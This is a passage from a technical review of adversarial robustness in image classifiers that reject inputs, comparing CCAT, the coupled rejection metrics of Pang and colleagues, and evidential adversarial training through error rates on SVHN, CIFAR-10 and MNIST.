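CCAT did much better than adversarial training under the unfamiliar norms, and its clean error without rejection was lower (10.1% compared with 16.6%). It had no advantage against the attack it was trained on. Stutz and colleagues attacked CCAT thoroughly, but stronger attacks probably exist, because the measured error depended heavily on combining many runs. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6%, and taking the worst result for each image over 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the same step raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%.

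Chen and colleagues later found some. In their tests, CCAT failed on 54.7% of SVHN images, slightly more than an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold (53.9%), even though they allowed both to reject more clean images. CCAT did much worse on CIFAR-10, as noted earlier, but still did better on MNIST at 0.4, where it failed on 24.5% of digits and the confidence threshold failed on all of them.

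### Learning when the classifier is wrong

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from true confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A deployed detector cannot compute this score because it doesn't know the correct class. When the predicted class has a probability above ½, true confidence is above ½ if the prediction is right and below ½ if it is wrong. For these inputs, the predicted class's probability and true confidence together identify every error.

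A detector has to estimate true confidence without the label. Pang and colleagues multiply the ordinary confidence $c$ by a factor $A$ between 0 and 1, which a small extra network computes from the classifier's features. The ideal factor is 1 for a right prediction. For a wrong one, it is the correct class's probability divided by $c$, which is at most $(1-c)/c$. Suppose that $A$ is within ξ/2 of the ideal factor and that $c > 1/(2-\xi)$. Then

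$$\text{right: } cA \ge c\left(1 - \frac{\xi}{2}\right) > \frac12 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } cA \le 1 - c + \frac{c\,\xi}{2} < \frac12$$

For example, when ξ = 0.2, the guarantee covers every input where the confidence is above 56% and the factor is accurate to within 0.1.

The difficulty is that last condition. An accurate factor already shows whether the prediction is right, and the attacker can look for inputs on which the factor is inaccurate. If the factor were accurate on all attacked images, it would give something close to a robust detector, which Tramèr's theorem could turn into a slow robust classifier. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only some inputs, such as about half of the adversarial ones in one of their experiments.

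The gains were small. The classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD at 8/255, and thresholds were set to keep 95% of correctly classified inputs. Accuracy on the accepted inputs was 58.2% with the new score and 57.3% with plain confidence. Plain confidence beat four detectors based on feature statistics, which scored between 52.7% and 54.9%. These attacks targeted only the classifier. Pang and colleagues also attacked the rejection score and found that their method still outperformed the alternatives. However, under the attacks of Chen and colleagues, it failed on 51.2% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than a confidence threshold did.

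In another experiment, they tested a strict rejection threshold on a robust network. They searched for the smallest change that both fooled the classifier and put the rejection score above its median on the training images.

| Rejection score | L2 change to fool the classifier | L2 change to fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, computed from the logits | 0.85 | 2.42 |
| Pang and colleagues | 0.87 | 3.28 |

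Even the energy score, which uses only the logits, made the attacker change the image almost three times as much. On ordinary networks, by contrast, attackers could match natural logits within the usual budget. However, a threshold at the median would reject about half of all natural images, the same serious drawback as the margin threshold derived above.

### Robust accuracy and rejection

A more robust classifier is not necessarily better at rejecting its own mistakes. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six adversarial training methods under identical conditions, rejecting inputs whose softmax entropy exceeded a threshold. Their rejection score was the share of all inputs that the system accepted and got wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. On clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images combined, the method IKL-AT was more accurate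 than standard adversarial training (69.9% compared with 68.1%) but had a slightly worse rejection score (8.00 compared with 7.85).

Many misclassified images also had low entropy. To keep errors under AutoAttack to 5% of accepted images, three of the stronger methods could accept only 18% to 26% of all images. The method that accepted 26% classified about 52% of all images correctly under this attack, so a score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect predictions would have let it accept about 55%.

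Sournac and colleagues then propose a seventh method, evidential adversarial training. The network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class and computes the probabilities as

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_j (e_j + 1)}$$

With ten classes, a class with 90 units of evidence gets a probability of 91% if the others have none, while 9 units would give it only 53%. Training limits how far an attack can move the logarithms of the values $e_k + 1$, which serve as logits. The method had the best average accuracy, 71.8%, and the best rejection score, 6.5 (lower is better). The strongest of the six existing methods had 70.3% and 7.7.

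AutoAttack may make all these rejection results look better than they are. As Pang and colleagues point out, it returns the original image whenever it fails to find an adversarial one, so the detector has to distinguish successful attacks from unaltered images. Their detector raised accuracy from 48.6% to 84.3% under AutoAttack, but accuracy reached only 58.2% under PGD. The main attacks in the 2026 comparison are also designed only to change the label, not to lower the entropy of the wrong prediction.
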